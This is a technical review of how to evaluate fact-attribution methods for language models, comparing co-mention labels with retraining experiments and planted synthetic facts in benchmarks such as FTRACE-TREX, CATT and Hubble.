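# Retraining with and without planted documents as causal ground truth for fact attribution

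## Facts, training documents and the labels that link them

Fact attribution is the task of finding the training documents responsible for a language model's recall of a fact. For example, when a model completes "Dante was born in" with "Florence", an attribution method tries to identify the documents that led to that answer. Such methods could help developers trace a false statement to its source or decide which texts to include in a training set. To evaluate the methods, researchers need to know which documents are correct for each fact. Most benchmarks count a document as correct if it mentions or states the fact. A stricter approach is to train a model with the documents and again without them, then measure how much recall of the fact changes. Some researchers also invent facts and plant documents about them in the training text, so that the model can't learn the facts from any other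 source.

Researchers first labeled documents by their content because this is easier than retraining. The case for retraining grew out of a puzzling result obtained with these labels in 2022.

### Facts and tests of recall

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model better predicts the next word or a masked word in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller and more specific collection. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) pretrained a model on 365 million web passages in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, whereas FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark for attribution in fine-tuning, has about 1.6 million short examples.

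Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), which is also how the public database Wikidata stores facts. To test a model, they turn the triple into a sentence with the object missing. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) wrote one sentence template by hand for each of 41 Wikidata relations and filled it with up to 1,000 facts. These prompts form the largest part of their test collection, LAMA. They define a model as knowing a fact if it fills in the missing object correctly.

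A recall measure scores how well a model recalls facts. The simplest is accuracy, the share of prompts for which the model's first choice is right, but the score depends heavily on how many of the model's top choices count. BERT-large, a model from 2018, put the right object first for 32 percent of these LAMA facts but had it among its top ten for about 60 percent. The probability the model gives to the right answer is more informative. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT-large gave Rome and Florence the same log-probability to one decimal, −1.8, or about 17 percent each. It listed Rome ahead of Florence, the right answer, so accuracy counts the fact as unknown, although a slight change in training could have reversed the order.

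Log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), is a third option. It is useful when p is close to 1 because it changes more there than the log-probability does. For example, when p rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the log-probability increases by less than 0.1, while the log-odds increases by 2.4.

None of these numbers shows where an answer came from. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might have learned to associate subjects with objects because they co-occur, without "understanding" the sentences that state the facts. They also treated their results as a lower bound, since a model that fails on one wording may succeed on another.

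### Ranking the documents

An attribution score is a method's estimate of how much one training document affects one model output. A gradient-based score compares the update that a document causes in the parameters with the update that would favour the answer. If the two point the same way, training on the document should have made the answer more likely, and the score is high. In TracIn, a widely used version, the score is a sum of dot products over saved stages of training:

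score(document, query) = Σₖ g(query, θₖ) · g(document, θₖ)

Here θₖ stands for the parameters at stage k and g for the gradient of the prediction error. Researchers often scale the gradients to unit length first, because a few documents with very large gradients would otherwise rank high for every query. Embedding-based scores compare the model's internal representations of the two texts instead of gradients.

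BM25, a standard search engine formula, ranks documents by word overlap with the query, without using the model. Each word that a document shares with the query adds to its score, and rare words add more. The weight of a word is log((N + 1) / Nₜ), where N is the number of documents and Nₜ is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1.56 million documents, a surname found in 15 of them has a weight of about 11.6, and a word found in half of them has a weight of 0.7. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and matches in long documents count for less.

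### How documents get their labels

A document gets a co-mention label if it contains both the subject and the object of a fact. It gets an entailment label if an annotator or a model judges that it states or implies the fact. Using co-mention labels in place of entailment labels relies on an assumption known as distant supervision. In *False Positive and Cross-relation Signals in Distant Supervision Data*, Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty (2017) describe it as the assumption that if a database links two terms, sentences containing both are likely to express the link. They checked this against the judgements of crowd workers and found that the share of false positives varied widely between relations.

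*T-REx* (Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2018) applied distant supervision to Wikipedia abstracts, the opening passages of articles. It identified the entities in 6.2 million sentences and matched them to Wikidata triples under three rules. AllEnt accepts a triple whenever a sentence mentions both its subject and its object, counting pronouns that refer to the article's topic. SPO also requires words that name the relation. NoSub treats every sentence in an abstract as being about the article's topic, so the sentence only has to mention the triple's other entity.

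In a sample record on the *T-REx* project page, NoSub matched the triple (Andorra, official language, Catalan) to the first sentence of the article on Andorra, which gives the country's name in Catalan but does not mention official languages. A later sentence states that the official language is Catalan but does not name Andorra. Strict co-mention labels, applied sentence by sentence, would therefore mark the first sentence and miss the later one.

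Elsahar and colleagues had crowd workers check 2,600 matches. The workers accepted 97.8 percent of those from NoSub, 95.7 percent from SPO and 88 percent from AllEnt. These figures are high, but the workers were told to accept a triple if the *document* explicitly mentions it, so the Andorra match would presumably have passed. Accuracy also varied widely between relations. AllEnt was right every time for membership of a sports team, 40 percent of the time for capitals, and only 14 percent of the time for shared borders, since two countries can appear in the same sentence for many reasons.

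Entailment labels avoid the crudest of these errors but introduce others. Chang and colleagues used a separate language model to judge whether any three consecutive sentences of a web passage support a fact. When they checked 100 accepted and 100 rejected passages by hand, they found 13 percent false positives and 11 percent false negatives. Just over half of the mistakes were passages that suggest a fact without strictly implying it, where the human judgement is also debatable.

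### One triple in FTRACE-TREX

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) combines T-REx and LAMA into a benchmark. T-REx provides the training documents and LAMA provides the queries. Both use the same triples, so each query has a list of matching documents.

For the triple (Mishal Husain, works for, BBC), the LAMA query is "Mishal Husain works for" followed by a blank. The matching T-REx sentence is about *Star Spell*, a programme that the BBC broadcast in late 2005 and on which Husain took over as word pronouncer. Akyürek and colleagues made two training examples from this sentence, one with "BBC" masked and one with "Mishal Husain" masked, and labelled both as proponents of the fact. In this field, a proponent is a training document that supports an answer or caused it, and FTRACE-TREX applies the label to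 any example that carries the right triple in T-REx.

The *Star Spell* sentence names Husain and the BBC, and a reader can guess that the BBC employed Husain, but the sentence does not state it. The label in effect records co-mention, although the benchmark presents its proponents as examples that express the fact. Training a model to fill in "BBC" in a sentence that contains Husain's name may well still strengthen the association that the query tests. Whether it did is an empirical question that neither kind of label can settle.

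The full benchmark has 31,479 queries and 1,560,453 training examples, which cover 552,381 distinct facts. A query has 83 labelled proponents on average, counting different maskings of the same sentence.

Akyürek and colleagues graded each method mainly by mean reciprocal rank, which is one divided by the position of the highest-ranked labelled proponent, averaged over queries. If the first labelled proponent appears in positions 1, 2 and 10 for three queries, the reciprocals are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and their mean is 0.533, or 53.3 on the benchmark's scale. Only the first labelled proponent counts, so a method can rank one proponent first, miss the other 82 and still get a perfect score for that query.

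### The 2022 result

Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-base, a model with 580 million parameters, on the T-REx examples. They kept only the queries that the model had learned during fine-tuning, meaning those for which the right answer was not among its top three guesses before fine-tuning but was its first guess afterwards. They evaluated the methods on three random draws of 200 such queries.

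Scoring every training example with gradients would have taken too much compute, so each method ranked a shortlist of all the labelled proponents, BM25's top 100 results, 100 random examples with the same answer as the query, and 100 examples chosen at random. Because the shortlist contains so few wrong documents, it can raise the scores of the gradient and embedding methods but not lower them. It doesn't raise BM25's score, because it already includes the wrong documents that BM25 ranks highest.

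| Method | Scores from pretraining checkpoints | Scores from fine-tuning checkpoints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TracIn (gradients) | 62.38 | 48.56 |
| Embeddings | 60.59 | 64.29 |
| TracIn and embeddings combined | 67.66 | 58.52 |
| BM25 (no model) | 77.55 | 77.55 |
| Any example with the same answer | 14.50 | 14.50 |

BM25 reached 77.55 without any tuning. The best gradient and embedding variants, after extensive tuning, scored between 60 and 68.

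Later work with different models has mostly repeated the pattern. *DATE-LM* (2025) tested Pythia-1B on a smaller version of the benchmark and reported a mean reciprocal rank of 0.680 for BM25 and 0.350 for the best gradient method. Chang and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model and searched all 19.6 million T-REx sentences instead of a shortlist. BM25 scored 0.592 and their gradient method, TrackStar, scored 0.365.

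A word-matching formula did better than attribution methods at tracing predictions back to their training data, which is the task those methods are meant for. Akyürek and colleagues leaned towards reading this as a failure of the methods and concluded that they had a lot of room for improvement. The result could also mean that the labels measure something other than cause.

Some evidence suggests that the labels may be at fault. TracIn matched them better with checkpoints from pretraining than with checkpoints from fine-tuning, which is odd if the labelled documents taught the model these facts during fine-tuning. In a later comparison, the top score went to *FASTTRACK* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2024), which uses a separate language model to check whether each candidate text supports the query. On 100 queries and a pool of 10,000 examples, it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision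 and completeness) of 0.72, against 0.40 for BM25. The method is good at finding supporting text, but because it never examines the trained model, it would return the same list whether the model had learned the fact from those documents or elsewhere.

Interventions on the model gave more direct evidence. Chang and colleagues found that an extra training step on one of TrackStar's top documents raised the probability of the answer about twice as much as a step on one of BM25's top documents. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed every labelled proponent of 50 facts and retrained. Accuracy on those facts fell by only 9 percentage points.

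### What the benchmark's makers warned about

Akyürek and colleagues themselves listed several reasons why a labelled document might not be a cause. The most important is prior knowledge. mT5's pretraining text includes all of Wikipedia, so it already contained the facts in T-REx. Their filter removes queries that the model could already answer, but they noted that an answer outside the top three may still be "close to the surface". Fine-tuning then needs to add very little to move that answer to first place, and the labelled documents get credit for knowledge that came mostly from pretraining.

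Inference from other facts causes the opposite error, in which a document contributes but gets no label. A model could learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that says so, or from one that says he was born in Honolulu. T-REx mostly identifies the literal statement. Chang and colleagues found an example of such inference in their web corpus. For a query about a man's native language, TrackStar's highest-ranked document says he was born in Amsterdam. It does not state that he spoke Dutch, but it gives good reason to guess so. Under labels based on literal statements, retrieving that document counts as a mistake. Akyürek and colleagues built a companion dataset, FTRACE-SYNTH, from invented entities to exclude both prior knowledge and this kind of inference.

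They also acknowledged that the T-REx annotations are semi-automatic and contain errors. A larger or better-checked set of annotations would reduce those errors, but it would not solve the problem of the Honolulu sentence or of a fact that the model had already partly learned from Wikipedia.

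## What it means for a document to have caused a recalled fact

Retraining with and without a document is a simple idea, but the number it produces depends on several choices, and some researchers reject the most common version as a standard.

### The removal effect

Let S be the training corpus. Training also depends on chance, because the software draws the model's starting parameters and the order of the documents at random. A number called the seed fixes those draws, so Train(S, seed) stands for one finished model. Let r be a recall measure for one fact, such as the probability that the model gives to "Florence" as Dante's birthplace. For a set of documents R within S, the removal effect is

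effect(R) = E[r(Train(S, seed))] − E[r(Train(S∖R, seed))]

Here S∖R is the corpus without R, and E is the average over seeds. A positive effect means the documents helped the model recall the fact. *From Behavior to Provenance* (Bouadi, Bouarour et al., 2026) defines the effect of removing training data in the same way. Nobody can train with every possible seed, so in practice each average comes from a handful of runs.

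The procedure is called leave-one-out when R is a single document and leave-group-out when R is a set, such as every document that states the fact. Researchers can also add a document to a corpus that lacks it. If the rest of the corpus stays the same, this gives the same number as leaving the document out, because both methods compare the same two corpora. The number changes if the starting corpus also lacks other relevant documents.

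Suppose that documents A, B and C all state one fact, and that retraining gives these results:

| Training corpus | Average recall |
| --- | --- |
| Full corpus | 0.80 |
| Without A | 0.78 |
| Without A, B and C | 0.10 |

Document A has a removal effect of 0.02, and the group of A, B and C has an effect of 0.70. If B and C also have effects of 0.02 each, the three individual effects sum to 0.06, less than a tenth of the group's. The model can learn the fact from any of the three, so removing only one barely lowers recall. The recall of 0.10 that remains without all three comes from elsewhere, perhaps from guessing a common answer or from inference. If a corpus with A but without B and C gives a recall of 0.65, then adding A to a corpus that lacks all three raises recall by 0.55, although removing A from the full corpus lowers it by only 0.02.

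### Choices inside the definition

A document's effect on a model depends on the behaviour measured, the change made to the data and the training process that turns the changed data into a new model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, varied these one at a time. They used a simple image classifier whose training has a single best solution, which let them compute the effects accurately and without seed noise. The ranking of the training examples still changed. For example, removing an example produced a different ranking from giving it extra weight. Two attribution methods can therefore disagree without either being wrong, because they may be estimating different effects.

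The choice of recall measure matters even when the measures look interchangeable. Li and colleagues got identical rankings from the prediction loss and from a "soft margin" that always rises when the loss falls, but a different ranking from the raw score of the right answer. Even measures that always rise and fall together can disagree once they are averaged over seeds. Suppose two runs on one corpus both give the right answer a probability of 0.5, while two runs on another corpus give it 0.9 and 0.1. The average probability is 0.5 for both corpora, but the average log-probability is −0.69 for the first and −1.20 for the second.

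Accuracy does not change when the probability of the right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, because that answer is still the model's first choice. Partly for this reason, *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) used a continuous measure instead of recording only right or wrong: the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest score of any wrong class.

Researchers must also decide what replaces the document. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates a similar problem in the philosophy of causation. Suzy, who is allergic to coconut, steals a coconut cake from a shop, eats it and falls ill. The theft made her ill if the alternative was leaving without the cake, but not if it was paying for the same cake.

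A document that gives Dante's birthplace as Florence could be removed before retraining, replaced with an unrelated text of the same length, or kept with only the birthplace cut out. The last option isolates the effect of the statement from that of the rest of the document. Changing "Florence" to "Rome" would also leave the rest intact, but it would train the model on a competing answer, so the fall in recall would mix the effect of losing the true statement with the effect of adding the false one.

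Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, used replacement in a small pretraining experiment. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, and runs with the same seed were bit-for-bit identical up to step 200. At that step, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in a batch. The new row contained a short passage about a real person, Jimmie Nicol, in one version and an invented person, Gizmo Harrington, in another. The surrounding text was the same in both, so comparing these two versions isolates the effect of the passage. Comparing either version with an untouched twin run would also include the effect of changing the rest of the row.

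The distinction affected the results. Fifty steps later, models that had seen a passage predicted it better than models that had seen the other passage, by about 0.04 nats (units of log-probability), at all eight seeds. Comparisons with the untouched twin would have been misleading, because the largest such difference at the end of training, 0.05 nats, was on a passage that the model had never seen. Speck and Shepard attributed this to drift that all the altered runs shared.

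### Equal updates and random removals

Deleting documents can shorten training, which replacing them avoids. If a model trains once through its corpus in fixed-size batches, removing 5 percent of the text removes 5 percent of the updates. Recall may then fall because the model trained for less time, regardless of what the deleted documents contained.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the same fault in a drug trial. Giving patients a useless drug may still speed their recovery through the placebo effect rather than the drug itself. A proper intervention is "surgical", meaning that it can change the outcome only through the supposed cause. Holding the number of updates fixed removes one unwanted route to the outcome. A separate run that deletes an equal amount of randomly chosen text serves as the placebo, since it shows the effect of deletion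 regardless of content.

Bouadi and colleagues used both controls in their October 2026 study of a tabular foundation model, which predicts missing labels in a table from a few labelled rows. The model learns from synthetic practice tasks and is tested on 22 real datasets. Here the tasks correspond to documents, and performance on the datasets corresponds to recall. The researchers generated 5,000 tasks once and used that fixed set throughout. A generator that kept producing new tasks during training could have supplied close substitutes for the ones they removed.

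Every run used the same architecture and 30,000 updates, with four tasks per update. Keeping the number of updates equal has a small drawback. When the researchers removed 5 percent of the tasks, the model saw each remaining task about 25 times on average, compared with about 24 times in the full corpus.

The researchers used an attribution method to rank the tasks, then retrained the model from scratch without the top 5 percent. Mean ROC-AUC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell by 0.013. In four matched runs that each left out a random 5 percent, it fell by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004. The additional drop of 0.011 is due to which tasks were removed. This is a clear difference, although four random runs give only a rough idea of the spread. Removing the lowest-ranked 5 percent raised the score by 0.003. Removing the top 10 percent lowered it by 0.012,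 so removing twice as many top-ranked tasks did not lower it further.

A stricter comparison included only tasks with a planted "shortcut", a misleading clue to the right answer. Removing the highest-ranked of these tasks lowered performance on tests involving shortcuts by 0.043, compared with 0.016 for removing the same number of random tasks with shortcuts. Some tasks therefore mattered much more than others, even though all carried the same label. A similar control for fact recall would remove random documents about the same person that do not state the fact.

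### The argument for retraining as the standard

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) is typical of the field in treating the change in test loss after removal and retraining as a natural "ground-truth" attribution. The case for doing so has three premises:

1. To attribute an answer to a document is to say that the document helped to make the model give that answer.
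2. A claim about what made something happen is a claim about what an intervention would change. If the document had been absent, recall would have been lower.
3. Retraining without the document is that intervention.

If all three hold, retraining tests an attribution claim directly. Labels and attribution scores are then only predictions of what retraining would show.

The first premise is not true of everything that people call attribution. A reader who wants to check an answer needs a document that states it, whether or not the model learned from that document, so entailment labels are the right standard for that purpose. But the question is causal when a developer wants to know which text a model learned a falsehood from, or when a benchmark is meant to trace a model's knowledge to its training data.

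The second premise has a long history in philosophy. David Lewis described a cause as "something that makes a difference", and manipulability theories hold that a cause is something one could use to change its effect. Critics object that these theories are circular, because to manipulate something is already to cause a change in it, and that they tie causation too closely to what humans can do. Neither objection matters much here, because researchers who retrain models are trying to measure causes, not to define causation in non-causal terms, and they can change the corpus. *GUDA* (2026), which studies the removal of whole groups of training images, similarly uses "counterfactual" only in an operational sense, for a comparison between models trained with and without a group.

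The third premise depends on how carefully the experimenters retrain. If both models get the same number of updates and the experiment includes a random control, deleting the documents changes little else. The harder objections concern redundant documents, the rest of the corpus, and the difference between one model and the training procedure that produced it.

### When several documents each suffice

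The second premise can fail when a fact has several sources. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) gives the common definition of overdetermination as the presence of two or more distinct sets of causes, each sufficient for the outcome. If two rocks hit a bottle together and either would have broken it, the bottle still breaks when one of them is taken away. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that tests that remove one cause at a time systematically miss such causes.

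K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, used this problem to argue against leave-one-out as a gold standard. In their illustration, two neighbouring training points hold a classifier's boundary in place. Removing either point barely moves the boundary, but removing both changes it completely, so it would be misleading to call the points uninfluential. In a toy dataset from *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026), every point in a cluster of two or more has a leave-one-out value of zero, and only the one isolated point has a nonzero value. By the same logic, a fact stated on a thousand web pages would seem to have no source under leave-one-out.

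This objection can be answered by removing the documents as a group. In the example above, leave-group-out gives A, B and C a joint effect of 0.70. A's own effect of 0.02 is also correct, but it measures only the effect of removing A while B and C remain. If a publisher withdraws only A, the model's successor should know the fact almost as well as before. Overdetermination therefore means that a document may have contributed to the model's knowledge of a fact even if removing it alone changes nothing, but intervention can still be the standard for causation.

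Researchers still have to choose the group. If they overlook one paraphrase, the model may learn the fact from it, and the effect of removing the group will look small. If they remove every document that mentions Florence, recall will fall for reasons that have little to do with Dante. They usually find the group by searching or by using entailment labels, so errors in the labels carry over into the causal test. A group effect also does not show how much each document contributed. Three documents have 7 non-empty subsets and ten have 1,023, so researchers who want individual shares train on random samples of subsets rather than on all of them.

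A more awkward case arises when the model trains on A first and learns the fact from it. By the time the model trains on B, it already predicts the answer well, so B causes only a small update. A caused the model to learn the fact in that run, but if the researchers remove A, B causes a large update and the model learns the fact anyway. Philosophers call this preemption. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, one assassin shoots a dictator while a second stands ready and holds fire. The first assassin caused the death, even though the second would have killed the dictator otherwise.

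*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) adopts Joseph Halpern's solution, which is to hold some of the surrounding facts at their actual values during the test. If the second assassin still does not fire, the death does depend on the first. The equivalent in training would be to repeat the run without A while keeping B's update as small as it was in the original run. Ordinary retraining lets B's update grow, so it can show whether the model needed A, but not whether the model first learned the fact from A.

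### Dependence on the rest of the corpus

Document A's effect was 0.02 when B and C were also in the corpus and 0.55 when they were not. A removal effect is defined only relative to a reference corpus, the set of documents against which researchers measure it. K and Søgaard conclude that influence is not a stable relation between a training example and a test example, even for simple models whose training always reaches the same solution.

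*Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) reports that removing the example with the highest leave-one-out value increased the test loss sharply, but removing the top two examples had less effect, on average, than removing only the first. The second example's rank was based on a corpus that still contained the first, and was a poor guide to its effect once the first had been removed.

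A document's effect is therefore not really a property of the document itself, but this is no reason to give up the standard. Most causes work only against a background, and for a claim about an existing model the background is not arbitrary, because it is the corpus on which the developers trained that model. Applying an effect measured on one corpus to another is risky. An effect of 0.55 from a small experimental corpus would be poor ground truth for a web-scale corpus in which B, C and many other pages state the same fact. Invented facts make the background easier to control, since the experimenters know how many documents state each one, but the result still applies only to facts with that number of sources.

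The training procedure is also part of the background. Bouadi and colleagues caution that the effects they report depend on the optimizer, the training budget and the initialization, and are not intrinsic to the tasks.

### This model or the training recipe

The removal effect, as defined above, averages over many models that share a training recipe, but a user who asks why a model answered "Florence" is asking about that specific model. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) raise the same objection to earlier research on memorisation, which compared how well a model predicts a text with and without training on it. They argue that averaging over training runs measures memorisation by an architecture rather than by a specific model.

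Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, express the problem as a split in prediction error. Suppose that a method predicts recall from the choice of training documents. Its expected squared error is

(prediction − average recall)² + variance of recall across seeds

A better method can reduce the first term but not the second. If two runs on the same corpus give recall of 0.95 and 0.65, the choice of documents cannot explain the difference.

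Their solution is to fix the seed and everything else that is random. The effect for one model is then

effect(R, seed) = r(Train(S, seed)) − r(Train(S∖R, seed))

A developer can repeat a training run exactly, apart from the documents under test, whereas medical researchers can't give the same patient both the drug and the placebo. Averaging the fixed-seed effect over seeds gives the expected effect, so the two are consistent.

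A fixed-seed effect can still be hard to interpret, because a small change early in training affects every later update. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, introducing a new passage moved the final parameters 44 percent as far as changing the seed did. The distance was almost the same whether the passage was fluent prose or random characters. The models' behaviour differed much less than their parameters did. Even so, a fixed-seed effect of 0.02 could be real for one model and have nothing to do with document A's content, since almost any other change to the batch might have moved recall as much. K and Søgaard found almost no correlation between leave-one-out values from runs with different starting parameters.

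Averaging over seeds reduces this accidental component, which makes the expected effect the better standard for judging attribution methods. The expected effect can also support a claim about a particular model. Lewis held that when outcomes depend on chance, one event causes another if the second would have been much less likely without the first. On that view, a document can be a cause of a model knowing a fact because it made training much more likely to produce a model that knows it.

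A document can change the outcome of every run and still have an expected effect of zero. Suppose every run has recall of 0.5 with the document, but without it half of the runs have recall of 1 and the other half 0. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) therefore proposes comparing the full distribution of outcomes with and without the document, including the variance.

Neither version is available to someone who has only the finished model. For this case, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, measure how sensitive the model is to a document now rather than how much the document contributed. They continue training the finished model with and without the document and compare the results. A model may have learned a fact from a document so well that more training on the document changes almost nothing.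 Its sensitivity to the document would then be close to zero, even if the document's removal effect were large.

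## Planting documents to create facts with known sources

To measure the effect of removing a natural fact's sources, researchers first have to find every document that states the fact. With planting, they invent a fact and write every document that states it, so they know all its sources before training starts.

### The procedure

Experimenters first need facts that the model cannot have learned already. Akyürek and colleagues randomly linked numbered, fictional entities. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) used three language models to write encyclopedia articles about fictional people, places and events, then used a language model to discard any title that seemed to match something real. The remaining 3,537 articles form the FakeWiki benchmark.

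The answers should also be hard to guess. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) invented people and wrote short biographies that give each person's nationality, birthplace, date of birth, university, email address, occupation and a long random identifier. They drew the nationality from a database of real people and then chose a name to suit it, so models that had never seen the biographies could guess some of the nationalities from the names. They could not guess the identifiers this way, because those were random.

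Next, the experimenters write the documents, preferably in different wording from the test questions. CATT, the benchmark of invented facts in the October 2026 study by Yu and colleagues, includes made-up functions that return the same value for every input. The test questions begin with "The output of" and use new inputs. Neither that phrase nor those inputs appear in the documents that teach the functions, so a model can't answer by completing a string from its training data.

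The ordinary training text may contain accidental matches, so the experimenters search for and delete them. For planted texts of up to 40 tokens (words or fragments of words), Wei and colleagues looked for exact copies in the corpus. For longer texts, they looked for any shared stretch half as long as the text. They deleted 7,540 web documents, less than 0.002 percent of the total. Very short planted texts would have matched many unrelated pages, so the experimenters dropped those texts instead of deleting the pages. Exact matching misses a page that states the same fact in other words, but such a page is unlikely to exist for an invented fact.

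The experimenters then randomly choose which facts enter the corpus, how many copies each one gets and where the copies go. Otherwise the easiest facts might end up among the planted ones, and planting would look more effective than it is.

Finally, researchers train one model with the planted documents and another without them, and test both on the same facts. They must make the same deletions from both corpora and train both models for the same number of updates.

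### What planting settles and what it leaves open

For a random identifier, recall without the planted documents is practically zero, so the recall of a model trained on them equals the effect of removing them all. This doesn't hold when a model can guess the answer. Suppose a model trained on the biographies gives the right nationality 90 percent of the time, and a model trained without them gets 40 percent right from the names alone. The biographies then account for 50 percentage points of recall.

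Some of those 50 points may have little to do with the individual facts, because a model trained on thousands of biographies in one format also learns the format. Wei and colleagues randomly held back some biographies and found that models trained on the rest gave the held-back ones a higher likelihood than models trained on no biographies did. Comparing planted and held-back biographies within one model removes this general improvement, which applies to both.

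These comparisons show that the planted documents for a fact together taught it to the model, but not how much each document contributed. The model might have learned the fact from any one of them or might have needed several, and an answer key built from the planting records labels them all as proponents either way. When a fact has more than one planted document, only retraining on different subsets of them can distinguish these cases.

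CATT contains examples of both possibilities. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on 50 facts at a time, varying the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50 and keeping the number of training steps at about 1,000. With one document per function, the model answered 88.5 percent of the test questions correctly, and with five or more it answered all of them correctly. The additional documents were therefore largely redundant.

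The benchmark's other facts are rules for sorting objects, for example that suitcases with a red strap go to the Birch queue and all others to the Cedar queue. The questions describe combinations of properties that don't appear in the documents. Before training, the model answered half of them correctly, which is chance level. After 200 passes over one document per rule, it answered only 55 percent correctly. After four passes over 50 differently worded documents per rule, it answered 96 percent correctly.

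The model therefore learned almost nothing about a rule from a single document, even though that document was the rule's only possible source. An answer key based on planting alone would have listed that document as the cause of whatever the model answered. Yu and colleagues left these one-document models out of their attribution tests because the scores would have measured noise.

### FTRACE-SYNTH and the reversed ranking

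FTRACE-SYNTH is the synthetic counterpart of FTRACE-TREX. It has 5,000 entities, each identified only by a number. Every entity appears under four names, two with Arabic numerals and two with Roman numerals, so "entity-4" is also "IV-entity". Akyürek and colleagues took 37 relations from T-REx, added paraphrases, and linked the entities at random to produce 50,000 facts. They combined these facts in pairs to make 3.19 million training examples. For example, the answer to the query "entity-3300 was written in ___" is entity 997. A queried fact has 62 labelled proponents on average.

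The pretrained model, mT5-base, answered none of the queries correctly, but it answered 81 percent correctly after fine-tuning on the examples. The pretrained model is an imperfect control because it had not been trained on the format, but this hardly matters here because a model that had learned only the format would still have to choose among 5,000 entities. Other facts don't help with the answer either, because the links are random. Therefore, for each fact that the model learned, the examples that state it must together have taught it.

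The evaluation used only learned facts, in two random draws of 200 queries:

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Share of top ten that are labelled proponents (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TracIn (gradients) | 100.00 | 99.50 |
| Embeddings | 99.58 | 97.12 |
| BM25 (no model) | 87.69 | 52.02 |
| Any example with the same answer | 36.47 | 30.43 |

BM25 had performed better on real facts. For two reasons, the reversal is weaker evidence than it seems that gradient methods can find causes once the labels are reliable.

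Each method again ranked only a shortlist, so the gradient and embedding scores are upper bounds, while BM25's score is exact. On real facts, the methods favoured by the shortlist lost anyway, so they would also have lost in a full search. Here the favoured methods won, and searching all 3.19 million examples could bring TracIn below 100.

The other is that Akyürek and colleagues made the facts new to the model and reduced the word overlap between queries and training examples at the same time. BM25 can match "entity-3300" to examples that contain the same numeral, but not to examples that contain MMMCCC instead.

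Later results suggest word overlap matters more than novelty. CATT's facts are all invented, but its function names are rare words that appear in both the questions and the documents. BM25 did well on CATT, and most standard gradient methods did poorly. *DATE-LM* used real facts and changed the answers in some of the training examples, so matching words no longer reliably identified the right examples. With Pythia-1B, the best gradient method reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.836, against 0.771 for BM25. BM25 had been well ahead with the same model on FTRACE-TREX.

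### Hubble's matched models

Hubble, released in October 2025, has the most complete with-and-without design of these studies because it plants documents during pretraining and trains a matching model without them. Its eight core models cover every combination of two sizes (1 or 8 billion parameters), two corpora (100 or 500 billion tokens) and two versions (standard or perturbed). Wei and colleagues trained the standard models on filtered web text and the perturbed models on the same text, in nearly the same order, with planted documents added. The whole project took about 200,000 GPU-hours.

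The planted texts include biographies, book passages, chat logs and questions from standard tests. A training sequence in Hubble holds 2,048 tokens and usually contains several web documents. To plant a text, Wei and colleagues chose a sequence at random, inserted the text between two documents, and trimmed the sequence to its original length. Because the length stayed the same, the versions trained with and without planted texts received the same number of updates. No sequence contained more than one planted text, and no planted text was split across sequences. The planted texts made up 0.08 percent of the tokens in the smaller corpus and 0.016 percent in the larger one.

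Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and used a coarser scale for the smaller collections. They trained only one model for each combination, so they could not average over seeds. However, each model was trained on many texts at each number of copies, so a single run can show how average recall changes with repetition.

This reasoning works only if planting one text does not change how well the model recalls another. To check, Wei and colleagues trained three more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, each with one category of planted text: copyright, privacy or test questions. Each model performed on its own category like the model trained on all three. This rules out large effects between categories, but two biographies could still interfere with each other. Wei and colleagues considered it impractical to test every combination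 of texts.

#### Biographies

When the prompt contained the preceding part of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens almost always recovered the next detail if the biography had appeared at least 16 times. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only the person's name.

Recall also differed between details of the same biography. The models could complete a person's random identifier when they had the full preceding text, but not from the name alone. Given only a person's name and nationality, they chose the correct occupation from a list less than half the time. They chose most of the other details almost perfectly if the biography had appeared often enough. A planted document can therefore teach a model one of the facts it states and not another, so researchers need to test recall of each fact separately.

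Varied wording helped here too. Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases of the biographies. At high numbers of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model answered more name-only questions correctly when trained on paraphrases than when trained on exact copies.

#### Dilution and timing

Each planted text appeared as many times in the 100-billion-token corpus as in the 500-billion-token corpus, but models trained on the larger corpus memorized the texts less well on nearly all tasks. Wei and colleagues call this dilution. A text with 256 copies appears about once every 190 updates when training on the smaller corpus and once every 930 on the larger one. A removal effect measured on the smaller corpus would therefore be too high for the larger one.

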